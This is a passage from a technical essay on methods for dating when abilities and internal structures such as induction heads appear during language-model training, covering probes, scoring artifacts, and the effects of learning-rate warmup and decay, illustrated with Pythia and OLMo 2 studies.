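The evidence for a lagging readout is better on ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 nats when applied to hidden states from step 256, and by 0.15 nats for step 512. But English made up only 2% of the scored tokens, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training text. On the English articles alone, the best available swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats for step 256 and 0.06 for step 512, so most of the large gain at step 256 comes from languages that Pythia rarely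 saw in training.

### Changing how fast the readout learns

To test whether the readout's learning speed affects these dates, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. The models had the same initial weights and saw the same text in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the baseline.

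The researchers tracked the readout's features, which are its recurring directions, and noted when each was strongest. They also trained a probe to predict which of four frequency classes the next token would fall into, and compared its predictions with the model's own. The probe did better early in training, and the table shows when the model caught up.

| Readout learning rate | Median feature peak (step) | Model caught up with probe by (step) | Final loss (nats) |
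|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | 1,024 | 3.369 |

A faster readout developed earlier. At steps 256 and 512, the gap between the probe and the model was also smallest in the 4× run and largest in the 0.25× run. The final losses of these three runs differ by at most 0.04 nats, or 0.06 if we include a fourth run with a halved warmup.

Early in training, at step 128, the loss of the 4× run was 1.20 nats below the baseline and 2.08 nats below the 0.25× run. A researcher who ranked the three settings at that step would see a large advantage that had almost disappeared by the end of training. One training setting can therefore cause two models to show an ability at different times, even if they end up about equally good.

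The experiment has several limits:

- There was one training run per condition, so we don't know how much the dates vary by chance.
- Most of the checkpoints were at powers of two. Each shift in the median feature peak is a single checkpoint, and the true shift could be smaller or larger than a factor of two.
- The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, against about 10% in Pythia-1B. Its learning rate may matter less in larger models.
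- A different readout sends different corrections back to the rest of the network, so the hidden states changed as well.

I think the experiment provides good evidence that the readout's learning rate can shift when an ability appears, but little evidence about how large the shift would be in a large model.

The tests on Pythia are also limited because they only compare two answers. In one agreement task, the final Pythia-6.9B model scored the right verb above the wrong one 75% of the time, but the right verb was never its top choice among all tokens. A date for native expression therefore marks when the model scores the right word above the wrong one, and the model may produce the right word unprompted much later or not at all.

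### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe may find information that the model never uses, in which case the probe's first success does not mark when the model gained an ability. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that information is present, but not that the model relies on it. They also warn that a complex probe may compute the answer itself from unrelated details, so they recommend simple probes.

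They describe a test called amnesic probing. If u is the direction the probe uses, the researcher removes that direction from the hidden state,

h′ = h − (h·u / u·u) u

and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If performance drops, the model was probably using the information, although the removal may have damaged something else too. If nothing changes, the question stays open, because the model may hold the same information in another form.

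He and colleagues ran a related test on Pythia-1B at step 1,000. They removed eight directions from its hidden states, which took away at most 1% of their length, and the model's accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" fell from 78% to 50%. So the model was using something in those directions to choose the verb. But the directions came from the final readout instead of the probes, and by step 1,000 the model was already expressing much of what it had learned. The test therefore doesn't show that the model was using the information the probes found at step 512, when its outputs were still at chance.

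Other evidence that internal change can come first doesn't depend on probes. In grokking, for example, a network that has memorised its training examples gradually builds a general solution before its accuracy on new examples jumps. Barez and colleagues also cite a study of language models in which circuits for recalling facts formed while performance on those facts was flat. They caution that researchers have found nearly all such cases by working out the finished mechanism and then looking for it in earlier checkpoints.

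### The in-context learning score

The induction-head claim compares two kinds of measurement. Olsson and colleagues dated the heads by their attention patterns, which don't pass through the readout, and in-context learning by the loss, which does. An induction head makes a token more likely by adding a vector to the hidden state, and this vector lines up with the token's row in the readout. The head could therefore attend to the right place before the readout could turn this into a better prediction. The date for in-context learning would then be late, even though the date for the heads was right.

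The timing makes this plausible. Pythia's readout reorganises between about 1.1 and 3.4 billion tokens, which overlaps with the phase change in both the small and the full-scale models, although Pythia is a different family and its timing may not apply to these models. A delay of a billion tokens would be easy to see in the small models, but in the full-scale ones it could fall between two checkpoints and be missed.

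The in-context learning score is partly protected from the effects of a poor readout because it is the difference between two losses from the same checkpoint. The subtraction removes any loss that the readout adds equally at the 50th and 500th tokens, but not loss added mainly on tokens that become predictable only late in a text, such as an unusual name that has already appeared.

He and colleagues did not test this score. They included prompts that repeat a pair of nouns, the pattern an induction head continues, but these prompts had no two-way label for a probe to predict, so they report only the model's outputs. A fairly easy test would be to apply later readouts to early hidden states and recalculate the score. If the score's onset moved earlier, the original readout was probably delaying it.

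### Jumps made by pass/fail scoring

The scoring rule can distort a date even when the readout works well. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the researcher gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
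| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

Per-token accuracy rises in equal steps, but about 70% of the gain in exact match comes in the last step, so a graph of exact match would look flat and then rise sharply.

The date also depends on the length of the answer. If the onset is the point where exact match reaches 10%, a ten-token answer requires a per-token accuracy of 79%, and a five-token answer only 63%. If per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the onset comes about 74% of the way through that period for the ten-token answer and about 33% for the five-token answer. A researcher could make the onset coincide with different structures by choosing longer or shorter answers.

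A small test makes the flat part look even flatter. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument to explain emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. The paper scored GPT-3 models' outputs on multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Performance jumped sharply with model size when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on exact match.

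Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% of those abilities appeared under two pass/fail metrics. The significance of that figure depends on how many of the tasks use those metrics. More direct evidence came from Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities the models gave to each option. The study compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model.

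### Sharp changes in continuous measures

Later work found that scoring does not explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints of three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The probability the models gave to the right option followed the same pattern, although it is a continuous measure.

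The researchers also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. The score improved before the threshold. But a model that gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that before the threshold. The early improvement could come from making fewer confident wrong guesses, without any knowledge of the answers. A continuous score needs to be compared with a guessing baseline, as a pass/fail score does.

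Du and colleagues point out that performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved smoothly from the start. This makes it less likely that the models knew some MMLU answers earlier but could not yet handle the format. They suggest that MMLU is harder. But their result is better evidence for a real onset than for a sudden jump, because performance climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold.

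A continuous score can also hide sharp changes by averaging over them. If a model learns many skills suddenly but at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by tracking the loss on individual examples and splitting it by the direction in which the weights moved. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves identified the position of each digit. Splitting the loss by direction also identified the skill of carrying a digit.

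Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so finding one is not by itself evidence that the change was sudden.

Jumps can also show up in comparisons between training runs. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but that results across seeds can still fall into two clusters.

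### What to report

A study of when an ability emerges should report at least three measurements at every checkpoint: a continuous score for the ability, a probe's accuracy alongside its accuracy at initialization, and the model's own output on the same examples. He and colleagues also recommend trying readouts from other checkpoints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, adds that researchers should vary the prompts and remove worked examples from them, since part of an apparent ability may come from the prompt.

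| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The probe is already accurate at initialization | The probe can't date learning, because it can use the tokens in the prompt |
| The probe improves well before the output | The information has one date and its expression has another |
| The output improves but the probe doesn't | The probe is missing something, perhaps at another layer or position |
| Pass/fail accuracy jumps while a continuous score rises steadily | The scoring rule produced the jump |

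When the probe and the output give different dates, the researcher has to decide which one to compare with the date the structure forms. The relevant date is the probe's if the claim is that the structure computes the information, and the output's if the claim is that the structure makes the model give the right answer. As with thresholds and windows, researchers should make this choice before they see the curves.

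## Checking whether warmup explains the timing

A schedule artifact is a change in the network that results from a planned change in the training settings but that a researcher mistakes for a step in learning. Warmup is the obvious possible cause for induction heads, because in several studied models the heads form while the learning rate is still rising or soon after it peaks.

### What warmup does to the speed of learning

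In a linear warmup the learning rate rises by the same amount at every step. If warmup lasts W steps, the rate at step t is t/W of its peak. The sum of the learning rates so far gives a rough measure of how much the network has been able to learn. Counted in steps at the peak rate, it is

S(t) = t²/(2W) during warmup

S(t) = t − W/2 after warmup

During warmup, the sum therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps quadruples it. After warmup, every step adds the same amount.

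In Pythia, warmup ends at step 1,430, after about 3.0 billion tokens.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Learning rate (share of peak) | Summed learning rate (peak-rate steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 | 18% | 23 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 36% | 92 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 70% | 350 |
| 1,430 | 3.0 | 100% | 715 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 100% | 1,285 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 100% | 2,285 |

The first 512 steps amount to only 92 steps at the full learning rate. The next 488 amount to 258, and the 1,000 after that amount to 935.

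Warmup can make a steady process look sudden. Suppose each training step at the peak learning rate moves a structure 0.1% of the remaining distance to its final form. The table compares the structure's progress under Pythia's warmup with its progress if training had used the peak rate from the start.

| Step | Progress with warmup | Progress without warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2% | 23% |
| 512 | 9% | 40% |
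| 1,000 | 30% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 72% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 95% |

Without warmup, growth is fastest at the first step and then slows down. With warmup, the same process hardly moves at first, is fastest at about step 1,200, and then levels off, so its graph would have the S-shape of a phase change. A slower process, one that closes less than about 0.07% of the distance per step, would accelerate until the end of warmup and then slow down.

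Warmup also brings unrelated onsets closer together. If an ability takes four times as much learning as a structure, it appears at four times the step under a constant learning rate, but at only twice the step during warmup. With checkpoints at powers of two, the two onsets are one interval apart instead of two. Each doubling of the step count during warmup covers a fourfold range of summed learning rate, so more unrelated onsets can fall within it than within a later doubling. The chances of an accidental match in the section on dating are based on the assumption that unrelated onsets are spread evenly over doublings of the step count, so they may be too low for onsets during warmup.

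The summed learning rate is a crude proxy for learning. Pythia's optimizer is a version of Adam, which scales each weight's adjustment by the recent size of its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight), so each step moves a weight by very roughly the learning rate. If successive adjustments point the same way, the distance a weight moves during warmup grows with the summed learning rate, and so with the square of the step number. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance grows with the step number to the power of 1.5. A weight can also move a long way without the network learning anything useful. I would trust the square law for the direction and rough size of the shift warmup causes in an onset, but not for the step at which the onset occurs.

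### Onsets that fall inside Pythia's warmup

Several of the best-known developments in Pythia models occur wholly or partly during warmup, the first 1,430 training steps. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measured attention heads at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all of them. Accuracy on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples, began to improve at about the same time. This is another timing argument for induction heads, based on a different measure of in-context learning. At step 1,000, the learning rate was 70% of its peak and still rising.

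Grammar learning also overlaps with warmup. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked Pythia-1B's accuracy on sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Accuracy rose from near 50%, or chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, a period that includes nearly all of warmup.

Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, but there are no public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000. An onset in that interval could have come up to 430 steps before warmup ended or up to 570 steps after. In Pythia-1B, Xu found a strong induction head already present at step 1,000, so the end of warmup did not trigger the first one. The rising learning rate could still have determined when it formed.

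Warmup takes up 1% of Pythia's training but much more of a typical developmental graph. Song and colleagues, for example, chose 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of training steps. Six of them, including the untrained network, come before warmup ends.

The overlap is not confined to Pythia. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the hidden states of Pythia and OLMo-2 models through training. They collected the last layer's hidden state at the end of many texts and asked how many directions these states spread out in. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective number of directions is

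exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with half the variance each give a value of 2, while a split of 99% to 1% gives about 1.06. In both families this value first collapsed, then rose, then fell again. The collapse happened while the learning rate was rising, and Li and colleagues call it the "warmup" phase. During this phase, the models' outputs were repetitive and depended little on the prompt.

The evidence doesn't establish that the learning-rate ramp caused the collapse. Both families were still in warmup when it happened, so there is no model without a ramp to compare them with. Li and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve the ramp. They trained a small linear model by gradient descent and found the same sequence of phases, which they attribute to two features of language modelling: some tokens are much more common than others, and the hidden state has fewer dimensions than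 the vocabulary has tokens. In the first phase of this toy model, the common classes separate from one another. Removing either feature made the third phase disappear, so these controls provide little evidence about the first. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

### Replotting against a different clock

A cheap check is to replace the step count on the horizontal axis with a measure of how far the network has moved. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this for masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They had found an abrupt transition in training and wanted to know whether longer optimizer steps had merely squeezed ordinary learning into a shorter time. Warmup in their runs ended at step 10,000, well before the transition, which already made the schedule an unlikely cause. They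 also replotted the curves against three other quantities:

- the size of the weights
- the straight-line distance from the initial weights
- the length of the path the weights had travelled

The transition was abrupt on all of these axes. The path lengths are approximate because Chen and colleagues could only add up the distances between saved checkpoints, which leaves out any detours between them.

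Anyone can do the same with an open suite, since the calculation needs only the saved weights. But it tests only whether a change is sudden. Two onsets at the same step also have the same path length and summed learning rate, so if warmup made the structure and the ability appear together, they will still appear together whichever axis is used.

### Warmup in Olsson and colleagues' models

In the main text, Olsson and colleagues report that the phase change doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights). They conclude that no known outside factor set it off. But according to their technical notes on the small models, warmup lasts for the first 1.5 billion tokens and the phase change runs from about 1 to 3 billion. They acknowledge the overlap in those notes but don't discuss whether warmup could have affected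 the timing.

Both passages can be right, because the main text gives the window as 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and a warmup of 1.5 billion would have ended before then. But the small models are the ones with closely spaced checkpoints and experiments that removed heads, so the overlap affects the best-documented part of the case.

At about 1.05 million tokens a step, the small models' warmup lasts roughly 1,430 steps, which happens to match Pythia's. The phase change begins at about step 950, when the learning rate is two-thirds of its peak, and is a quarter complete when warmup ends. By the square law, the 950 steps before the phase change equal only about 320 steps at the peak rate, while the 1,900 steps of the phase change equal about 1,830. So warmup could have greatly lengthened the quiet period before the phase change, but it can't have compressed the phase change by much.

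Warmup probably didn't produce the phase change by itself. The one-layer models went through the same warmup without a phase change, and under the same schedule, the change came earlier in models whose architecture was altered to make induction heads easier to form. A fixed schedule can't explain why the timing differs between architectures, though it could partly explain why two changes within one model came so close together.

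Olsson and colleagues give no warmup length for the full-scale models. They refer readers to an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues. Its appendix describes the architecture and data but gives no learning-rate schedule, stating only that training was substantially similar to that of GPT-3 and its precursors.

Whether warmup overlapped with the phase change in the full-scale models depends on the missing warmup length. If they had the same 1.5-billion-token warmup as the small models, it ended before the phase change. If warmup took 1% of training, as it did in Pythia, it would have lasted about 4 billion of the 400 billion tokens that Askell and colleagues use in their estimates of training compute, and ended in the middle of the phase change. The main text's statement is some evidence against an overlap,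 since the people who wrote it knew the schedule. But they made the same general statement about a set of models that included the small ones, where warmup did overlap with the phase change. The original training configuration would settle the question.

### Induction heads under other warmups

If the end of warmup produced induction heads, they should appear near the end of warmup in every model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, provide a good check on this, although they were studying something else. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each and varied the number of sequences per step (B) and the number of tokens per sequence (C). They dated the heads to the point where the best head's score begins its steep rise. Including six Pythia models, the number of steps to that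 point was close to

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Warmup took 1% of training in all of their own runs, or about 10 million tokens. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, this is where the formula puts the heads relative to warmup:

| Sequences per step | Warmup ends (step) | Heads begin to form (step) | Heads begin to form (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,441 | 4,670 | 19 |
| 16 | 610 | 2,800 | 46 |
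| 512 | 19 | 780 | 407 |

With 512 sequences per step, the heads began to form after about 40 times as many steps as warmup took. By then warmup had been over for more than 700 steps, and the planned decay had lowered the learning rate to roughly two-thirds of its peak. So neither warmup nor its end can have made the rise in the heads' score look sudden. This is the best evidence I know of that induction heads form abruptly for reasons other than warmup.

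The table also shows that neither steps nor tokens alone determine when the heads form. With larger batches, the heads start forming after fewer steps but more tokens. The summed learning rate at the onset also varies. It is equivalent to about 3,450 steps at the peak rate with 4 sequences per step and, allowing for the decay, about 675 with 512 sequences per step.

Aoyama and colleagues did not test the schedule itself, because they used the same peak learning rate and 1% warmup in every run. Since warmup was a fixed share of training, runs with small batches had more warmup steps as well as later onsets. But by the square law, a warmup of W steps delays an onset that comes after it by only W/2 steps. That delay is about 1,220 steps for the smallest batch in the table and, even with the decay, fewer than 20 for the largest. Warmup therefore accounts for less than a third of the 3,900-step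 difference between their onsets.

Qu and Liu (2026) varied the learning rate schedule in *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*. They trained a two-layer transformer with MLPs on web text and scored its best head on random sequences of ten tokens repeated five times. A head that attends at random scores about 0.1 on this test. Their first runs each used one of three constant learning rates. To make the runs comparable, they kept the sum of the learning rate over all training steps the same in each.

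| Learning rate | Steps | Induction heads at a constant rate | Induction heads after a 100-step warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | 50,000 | No | No |
| 0.0006 | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| 0.006 | 500 | No | No |

At the highest rate, the heads were still missing when Qu and Liu extended the run with warmup to 5,000 steps.

The middle row is the important one. A 100-step warmup lowers the summed learning rate by only 1%, the equivalent of 50 steps out of 5,000, yet the heads formed only in the run with warmup. A change that small in the sum can't explain the difference. The first few steps at the full learning rate seem to have put the network in a state from which induction heads did not form within 5,000 steps. The heads still formed when the same rate was used after the first 100 steps, which counts against Qu and Liu's suspicion that a structure this delicate can't be built with a large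 learning rate.

They also tried different warmup lengths at the middle rate, and the heads formed fastest with 100 steps. Under the square law, a shorter warmup always makes the heads form earlier. That can't hold for every warmup length in these runs, because the heads never formed without warmup.

Qu and Liu present the work as an early exploration and mention no repeat runs, so the middle row could be due to a difference between seeds. If the result holds, a model may need some warmup to form induction heads at all. But that wouldn't mean the heads form when warmup ends, and Aoyama and colleagues' formula suggests that 19 steps of warmup can be enough.

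### The run with half the warmup

He and colleagues tested warmup directly for the readout, but not for induction heads. Alongside the 31-million-parameter models in which they changed the readout's learning rate, they trained one with the usual learning rate and a warmup of 715 steps instead of 1,430. The median step at which the readout's features were strongest was still 64, and the largest change in the features' strengths between consecutive checkpoints still ended at step 1,024. They conclude that warmup length doesn't change this timing at the checkpoints they used.

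Their last qualification matters because most of the checkpoints are at powers of two. He and colleagues don't calculate how large a shift to expect, but we can do so with the square law. If the readout's learning rate is m times the baseline, its summed learning rate during warmup is m × t²/(2W), so the number of steps it needs to reach a given sum is proportional to √(W/m). A fourfold learning rate should therefore halve the date, a shift of one checkpoint. Halving the warmup only doubles the early learning rate, so it should divide the date by √2, a shift of half a checkpoint.

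| Run | Median feature peak, predicted | Median feature peak, observed | Largest change, predicted | Largest change, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout at 0.25× | 128 | 128 | 2,180 | 2,048 |
| Baseline | (64) | 64 | (1,024) | 1,024 |
| Readout at 4× | 32 | 32 | 512 | 512 |
| Warmup halved | 45 | 64 | 724 | 1,024 |
| Warmup four times as long | 128 | Not reported | 2,048 | Not reported |

The numbers in brackets are the baseline dates from which I calculated the others. For the two runs with a different readout learning rate, the law correctly predicts all four dates to the nearest checkpoint. For the halved warmup, it predicts dates of 45 and 724, neither of which is near a checkpoint. The closest checkpoints are at 32 and 64 for the first date, and at 512 and 1,024 for the second.

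So the result is weak evidence that warmup has no effect. If the true baseline peak could lie anywhere in the range that rounds to 64, a shift of half a checkpoint would change the recorded date only about half of the time. An unchanged date is then only about twice as likely if warmup does nothing as it would be if the square law were exactly right. The date of the largest change adds little evidence. In the baseline run, steps 1,024 and 2,048 were almost tied, and one of the three fits chose 2,048, so a modest shift to an earlier date could easily have left the recorded date at 1,024.

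The shorter warmup did change measurements that don't have to be rounded to a checkpoint. At step 1,024, the loss was 0.52 nats below the baseline. At step 256, the gap in accuracy between the probe for the next token's frequency class and the model itself was smaller than in the baseline run and larger than in the run with the fourfold readout rate, as it should be if the rate doubled. At step 512, the gap was smaller than in either run. The comparison isn't exact, because the shorter warmup sped up the whole network and not just the readout, but the change is in the direction the square law predicts.

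The last row of the table offers a better test. He and colleagues trained a fifth model with a warmup of 5,720 steps, but left it out of their comparison because training stopped at step 4,769, before the learning rate peaked. That doesn't matter for this test. The law predicts that both dates should move by a full checkpoint, to steps 128 and 2,048. The checkpoints are public, so someone could test this by fitting the features to them, without training anything.

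### Varying warmup alone

To find out whether warmup explains the timing of induction heads, a researcher should train the same model several times with different warmup lengths and keep everything else fixed, including the data order, the batch size and the peak learning rate. Suppose the heads form at step 1,000 with a warmup of 1,430 steps. The possible explanations then predict different dates for the other runs:

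| Warmup (steps) | Onset depends on steps or tokens | Onset depends on summed learning rate | Onset depends on the end of warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 358 | 1,000 | 529 | 250 |
| 715 | 1,000 | 707 | 500 |
| 1,430 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,860 | 1,000 | 1,414 | 2,000 |
| 5,720 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

In the last column, the onset always comes 70% of the way through warmup. Checkpoints every 50 steps would be enough to distinguish between the three columns even in the run with 715 steps, but checkpoints at powers of two might not be. None of the runs needs to last much longer than 4,000 steps, so the whole set takes little compute for a small model. Each warmup length should have a few seeds, to show how much the onset varies by chance.

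These runs can't separate the effect of steps from that of tokens, because with a fixed batch size the two always rise together. Separating them requires a second set of runs with a different batch size and the same number of warmup steps. Judging by Aoyama and colleagues' formula, the result will probably fall between onset at a fixed number of steps and onset at a fixed number of tokens. Doubling the number of sequences per step should cut the steps to onset by about 23% and raise the tokens by about 55%.

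In every run, the researcher should record when the in-context learning score improves as well as when the heads appear. If the score improves at step 1,000 whatever the warmup, while the heads appear anywhere from step 529 to step 2,000, then the heads don't cause the improvement, and the two coincided originally only because of the warmup schedule used. If both shift together, the result supports the hypothesis but doesn't rule out a shared cause, because warmup changes how fast everything in the network develops.

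The shortest warmup should still be long enough for induction heads to form. Qu and Liu's results suggest that a run with no warmup might never form them, which would leave no onset to compare.

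## Checking later changes in the training schedule

After warmup, developers lower the learning rate, and they may increase the batch size, change the weight decay or switch to a new data mixture. Any of these changes can also produce a schedule artifact. Induction heads usually form too early for most of them to matter, but abilities that appear late in training often coincide with at least one.

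### What lowering the learning rate does

Each training step estimates the gradient from a single batch of text, so every adjustment to the weights contains some noise. At a high learning rate, the noise keeps the weights bouncing around the values that would give the lowest loss. Take a single weight x with loss ½hx², and add noise of variance σ² to its gradient. At a constant learning rate η, the weight never settles, and as long as ηh is small, its average loss stays above the minimum by about

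ησ²/4

Halving the learning rate halves this excess loss. Loss can therefore fall during learning-rate decay even if the weight was already centred on its best value. The improvement is real, but its timing depends on when the developers lowered the rate.

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over almost the whole run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of training and then lowers it quickly, which gives the loss curve a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports that loss hardly moved between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, while the learning rate was at its peak. An observer mistook this plateau for a stall. If two abilities stayed flat in such a run and then improved once decay began, the shared timing would be almost no evidence about whether one depends on the other, because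 decay is a shared cause.

### Quantization error: a trend that decay largely explains

Quantization means rounding a trained model's weights to fewer bits, such as 3 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. It usually raises the loss. Two studies from 2024 concluded that it does more damage to models trained on more data.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantized 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models. The loss added by quantization grew with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.53, so doubling the tokens multiplied it by about 1.45. They predicted that 2-bit and 3-bit quantization would severely damage models trained on 100 trillion tokens. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained separate models on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and also found that the added loss increased with training tokens.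 They suggested that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so rounding the weights destroys more information.

Comparing Pythia checkpoints can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a lower learning rate. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so after warmup, every later checkpoint has both more training tokens and a lower rate. Ouyang and colleagues used no checkpoints after step 98,000, to avoid repeated training data, but the learning rate was still a confounder because it had fallen to about 30% of its peak by then.

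In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) separated the effect of training length from that of learning rate decay. They measured quantization error as the loss after quantization divided by the loss before it, minus 1. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the error rose quickly at first, then stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. It did not rise sharply again until the learning rate began to fall. Under the power law, the error would have more than tripled between 1 and 10 trillion tokens.

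Developers often change the data while the learning rate decays, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a single dataset at a constant learning rate, up to 100 billion tokens. They branched off at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero. The error spiked during every decay and ended at a similar level each time, whereas the power law predicts that it would roughly triple between the shortest run and the longest.

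Kumar and colleagues' models had each finished their own cosine schedule, so unfinished decay can't explain their result. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated that design with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With cosine schedules, the error again grew with the amount of data, possibly because a longer cosine run spends more steps at very low learning rates. With a constant rate followed by decay, the error grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The paper describes this final decay as both 1,900 steps and 10% of training, which would be 19,000 steps in the longest run, so it is unclear whether the decay also got longer with more data in the constant-rate runs.

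They varied other settings too:

- **Peak learning rate.** Higher peaks gave smaller errors. A peak of 0.003 beat one of 0.001 even where the two runs had similar loss before quantization.
- **Weight decay.** Stronger weight decay also reduced the error, but by less.
- **Optimizer.** A variant of the optimizer that damped the late rise in gradient size left the error almost unchanged, so gradient size alone doesn't explain the spike.

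The likeliest explanation involves the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If rounding shifts each weight independently by a random amount with variance s², the loss near a minimum rises on average by

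½ s² × trace(H)

In the 160-million-parameter model, the trace and the quantization error both stayed level at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly in each decay. Sharpness also surged in each decay, but it had already risen early in the constant-rate phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked the 25 largest eigenvalues and found that only the top one rose in that early phase, while all of them rose during decay. Runs with higher peak learning rates ended with lower sharpness and a smaller trace. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the link between curvature and quantization error as a hypothesis because they did not change curvature independently of other factors.

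Data still has some effect, because the error rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. But most of the trend that the earlier studies attributed to data seems to come from the learning rate.

Learning rate decay could distort other measurements in the same way. If removing an attention head does more damage late in training, the head may have become more important, or the whole model may have become easier to damage. Removing randomly chosen heads at the same checkpoints would help tell these explanations apart. Ouyang and colleagues also took tiny weight changes between late checkpoints as a sign that a model was fully trained, but these changes scale with the learning rate, so they shrink during decay even if the model still has much to learn.

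### A new data mixture during decay

Many developers save their best data for the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is also falling. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) describe doing this for the OLMo 2 models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. The first stage takes at least 90% of the training compute, uses mostly web text and follows a cosine learning-rate schedule. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they cut this schedule short at about 4 trillion tokens, when the rate was still about a fifth of its peak. They then lowered the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens of a new mixture, which included more carefully filtered web pages, academic text and synthetic maths problems.

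They ran this second stage three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights, so the released model is not a checkpoint from any single run. It scored 67.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, up from 24.1% at the end of the first stage. A researcher who compared only those two models could not tell how much of the gain came from the decay, the new data or the averaging.

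Walsh and colleagues also tested several mixtures separately, each in a single run of 50 billion tokens with the rate falling to zero:

| Data during decay | Multiple-choice average | MMLU | Maths (200 GSM8K questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay (checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens) | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Same mixture as before | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, reference texts and instruction data | 74.2 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
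| Filtered web, reference texts and maths | 75.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

Decay on the old mixture raised the multiple-choice average by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 points on the maths mixture. It produced no detectable gain on the maths questions, where the 1.5-point difference is well within the noise for 200 questions. So the late jump in maths came from the new data, but most of the late rise in multiple-choice scores would have happened without it.

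This subtraction works only if the effects of decay and data are additive, which they may not be. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), researchers took a model with 630 million parameters, already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was maths. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, the final loss on maths was lower if they introduced the maths early and mixed it with web text than if they saved it all for the end, when the rate was close to zero and new data could hardly change the weights. At a constant rate, saving it for the end worked better.

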